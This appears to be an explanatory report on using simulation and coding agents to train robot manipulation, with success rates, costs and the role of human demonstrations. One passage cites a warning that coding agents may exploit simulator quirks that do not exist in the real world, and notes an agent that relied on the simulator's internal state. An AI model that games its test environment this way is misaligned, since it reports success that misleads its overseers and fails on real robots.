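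For matching performance, variety in the generated data matters as well as quantity. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies to stack cups, using a fixed total of 1,000 simulated demonstrations spread over 10 to 1,000 virtual scenes with different cups, layouts and backgrounds. Policies trained on more scenes did better in 100 new ones. When they instead added demonstrations in a fixed set of scenes, the gains levelled off.

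Most work on generated data for training robots to handle objects still starts from real demonstrations, according to Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI. Ai2's researchers instead used software to generate 5,704 hours of simulated robot movement in 94,200 environments without any real demonstrations. That is about 60% more hours than ABC-130K contains. On a real robot, the trained model could do several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The researchers left out cloth, rope, food and tasks such as fitting a peg into a hole, because they didn't consider simulators accurate enough for these.

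### Coding agents that build the practice world

By late 2026, coding agents could do much of the remaining engineering, including building the simulation. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) used no demonstrations. Gu and colleagues gave their agent 60 demonstrations per task. *Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three to five, which its agent studied as evidence when writing a control program. The table compares these systems and HARBOR on real robots.

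| System | What people supplied for each task | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| SimEX | A photo, a description of the objects, and resets between five practice runs | Moving plates 10/10, folding a towel 8/10, scanning and storing objects 8/10 |
| Encore | Five demonstrations | Passing a cube between two arms 9/10, turning a cup upside down 9/10 |
| Real2Worlds2Real | 60 demonstrations and video of the scene | Five precision tasks, 70% to 100% |
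| HARBOR, trained in its best simulator | Object models, a definition of success, the desired behaviour and recorded robot movements | Four tasks, 50% to 90% |

Collecting 60 demonstrations takes an hour and a half at a rate of 40 an hour. A policy cloned from them succeeded in 53% of runs on average across Gu and colleagues' five tasks. Further training in the agent's simulations raised the success rate to 91%, compared with 85% for the same amount of further training on the real robot. Simulation therefore replaced practice on the robot in this test, but not the initial demonstrations.

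SimEX needs even less from people. Its agent builds a rough simulation from the photo, invents practice tasks, writes a test of success for each one and improves a library of robot skills. It then moves to the real robot, where each practice run leads to a round of repairs:

1. Replay the same control program in simulation.
2. Correct the simulator where its behaviour differs from the robot's.
3. Write several possible repairs to the skills and try each of them in simulation.
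4. Choose one for the next run on the robot.

The five practice runs took about ten minutes of robot time per task. SimEX succeeded in 26 of 30 final trials, compared with 3 of 30 for the best competing method, a version of ENPIRE. The limit of five runs put ENPIRE at a disadvantage, since it normally relies on much more practice on the robot.

The towel result is notable because cloth is one of the materials Ai2's researchers avoided, and SimEX used only a coarse cloth simulator. Hu and colleagues argue that a rough simulator is enough because the agent learns procedures, such as flattening the towel after folding it, which depend less on exact physics than a trained policy does. A policy transferred straight from simulation folded the towel in only 2 of 10 trials. The agent also needed the practice runs. In a related test, with a second simulator in place of the robot, its skills almost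 always failed at first and improved sharply after one run and one repair.

Precise contact is still difficult to simulate. When Gu and colleagues tested systems on a task that required fitting a gear onto a board, one system built simulated gears without teeth and placed the shafts the wrong distance apart. After training in that simulation, the robot succeeded 40% of the time, slightly less than the 43% before training. Their own system reproduced the parts accurately enough for the robot to reach 93%. In HARBOR's tests, policies from one simulator lifted a box in every simulated run but in only 2 of 10 real ones.

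A coding agent can also rely on things that exist only in the simulator. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports success rates of 85% to 96% on three sets of simulated tasks without demonstrations, but its agent had direct access to the simulator's internal state. A real robot has to estimate that state from its cameras and other sensors. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that agents tend to treat the simulator as a complete description of the task, and so may exploit quirks that don't exist in the real world.

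Building the simulation also takes time. SceneSmith, an MIT system that furnishes virtual rooms from a text description, can take several hours per scene, according to MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data*. The system doesn't yet handle soft objects such as sponges.

### What the agents cost and how much help they get

The experiments in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), all run in simulation, used about $70,000 of computing for 27,600 test runs (about $2.50 each) and $36,500 of language-model use for 2,500 editing sessions (about $15 each). A simulated run cost about as much as one more human demonstration at the prices quoted for simple tasks. The agents save money only if a few sessions and runs can replace many demonstrations, or if suitable operators are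 hard to find.

Success in the same experiments varied with the agent. On five tasks, including plugging in a USB-C connector and routing a cable, the best agent's programs succeeded in 81% of cases after two rounds of feedback, compared with 82% for a human-written program. The weakest agent reached 44%. All the agents started with task-specific skills written by human experts, so programmers took over part of the demonstrator's role in this study.

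More detailed feedback also helped. In a separate test, agents that learned only how each run ended averaged 25%, while those that saw the result of each skill averaged 52%. When a robot failed to hang up a tool, for instance, agents with the coarser feedback kept changing the final reaching movement, although the error was an earlier misjudgement of where the tool's ring was.

Chen and colleagues name soft objects as one of three typical sources of failure, because handling them requires reasoning about their shape and points of contact, which is hard to do one small movement at a time. The cable was an exception, and most agents' programs routed it in 70% to 80% of cases, compared with 47% for the human-written program. The study didn't test any of these programs on a real robot.

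### When the instruction leaves out the goal

Kang and colleagues come closest to showing what demonstrations still add once a capable agent can practise on its own. They gave the same coding agent either three demonstrations or none, with the same tools and amount of practice. On 60 simulated household tasks whose instructions stated the goal, the finished programs succeeded in 96.3% of runs when the agent had been given demonstrations and 94.9% when it had not.

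Demonstrations mainly shortened the agent's search for a working program. Its first program worked at least once in 29 of the 60 tasks when it had demonstrations, but in only one task when it didn't. In one task, the agent succeeded only with demonstrations. The robot had to open a cabinet's bottom drawer, whose handle was too low to grip in the usual way. After 33 versions of its program, the agent without demonstrations concluded that the robot couldn't open the drawer, and its final program failed in all 50 test runs. The other agent had demonstrations of an operator opening the middle drawer by pressing down while pulling. It copied this movement and succeeded in all 50 runs.

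The opposite happened when the robot had to put a plate on top of a cabinet. The agent with demonstrations stopped after 11 versions of its program and failed in every run, while the agent without them kept searching, found a grip that worked and succeeded in every run. Each agent developed a program only once for each task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The results were different when instructions were vague. One task in a second set asked the robot only to build a tower from wooden blocks and boards, while the scoring software required a particular structure. On a group of ten such tasks, programs written with three demonstrations succeeded in 95 of 450 runs, and those written without any never succeeded. All 95 successes came from four tasks, and in each, the agent without demonstrations could handle the objects but didn't know what result the scoring software required.

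For these tasks, the agent with demonstrations worked out a goal from behaviour, as IRL is meant to do. Three demonstrations were enough partly because a language model already contains a great deal of information about towers and sorting. However, the agent wrote a control program rather than a reward that someone could use to train a different robot.

An agent given complete demonstrations could also confuse habits with goals, as IRL can. In a tic-tac-toe task, such an agent copied the operator's pauses between turns, ran out of time and succeeded in 5 of 50 runs. An agent that saw only still images from the same demonstrations succeeded in 21. When the task was stacking blocks, where the exact grip mattered, the agent with only images never succeeded, while the one with complete demonstrations succeeded in 43 runs.

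The scoring software requires the same tower for every user, so these tests don't measure whether an agent can learn one person's priorities. An agent that watched three dry crossings of layout A could probably write a program that avoids water. But it still couldn't tell whether w was 2 or 4, and if the two were equally likely, it would send the robot the wrong way in layout B half the time. To find out, it would need a crossing or a judgement from the person whose priorities it is learning.
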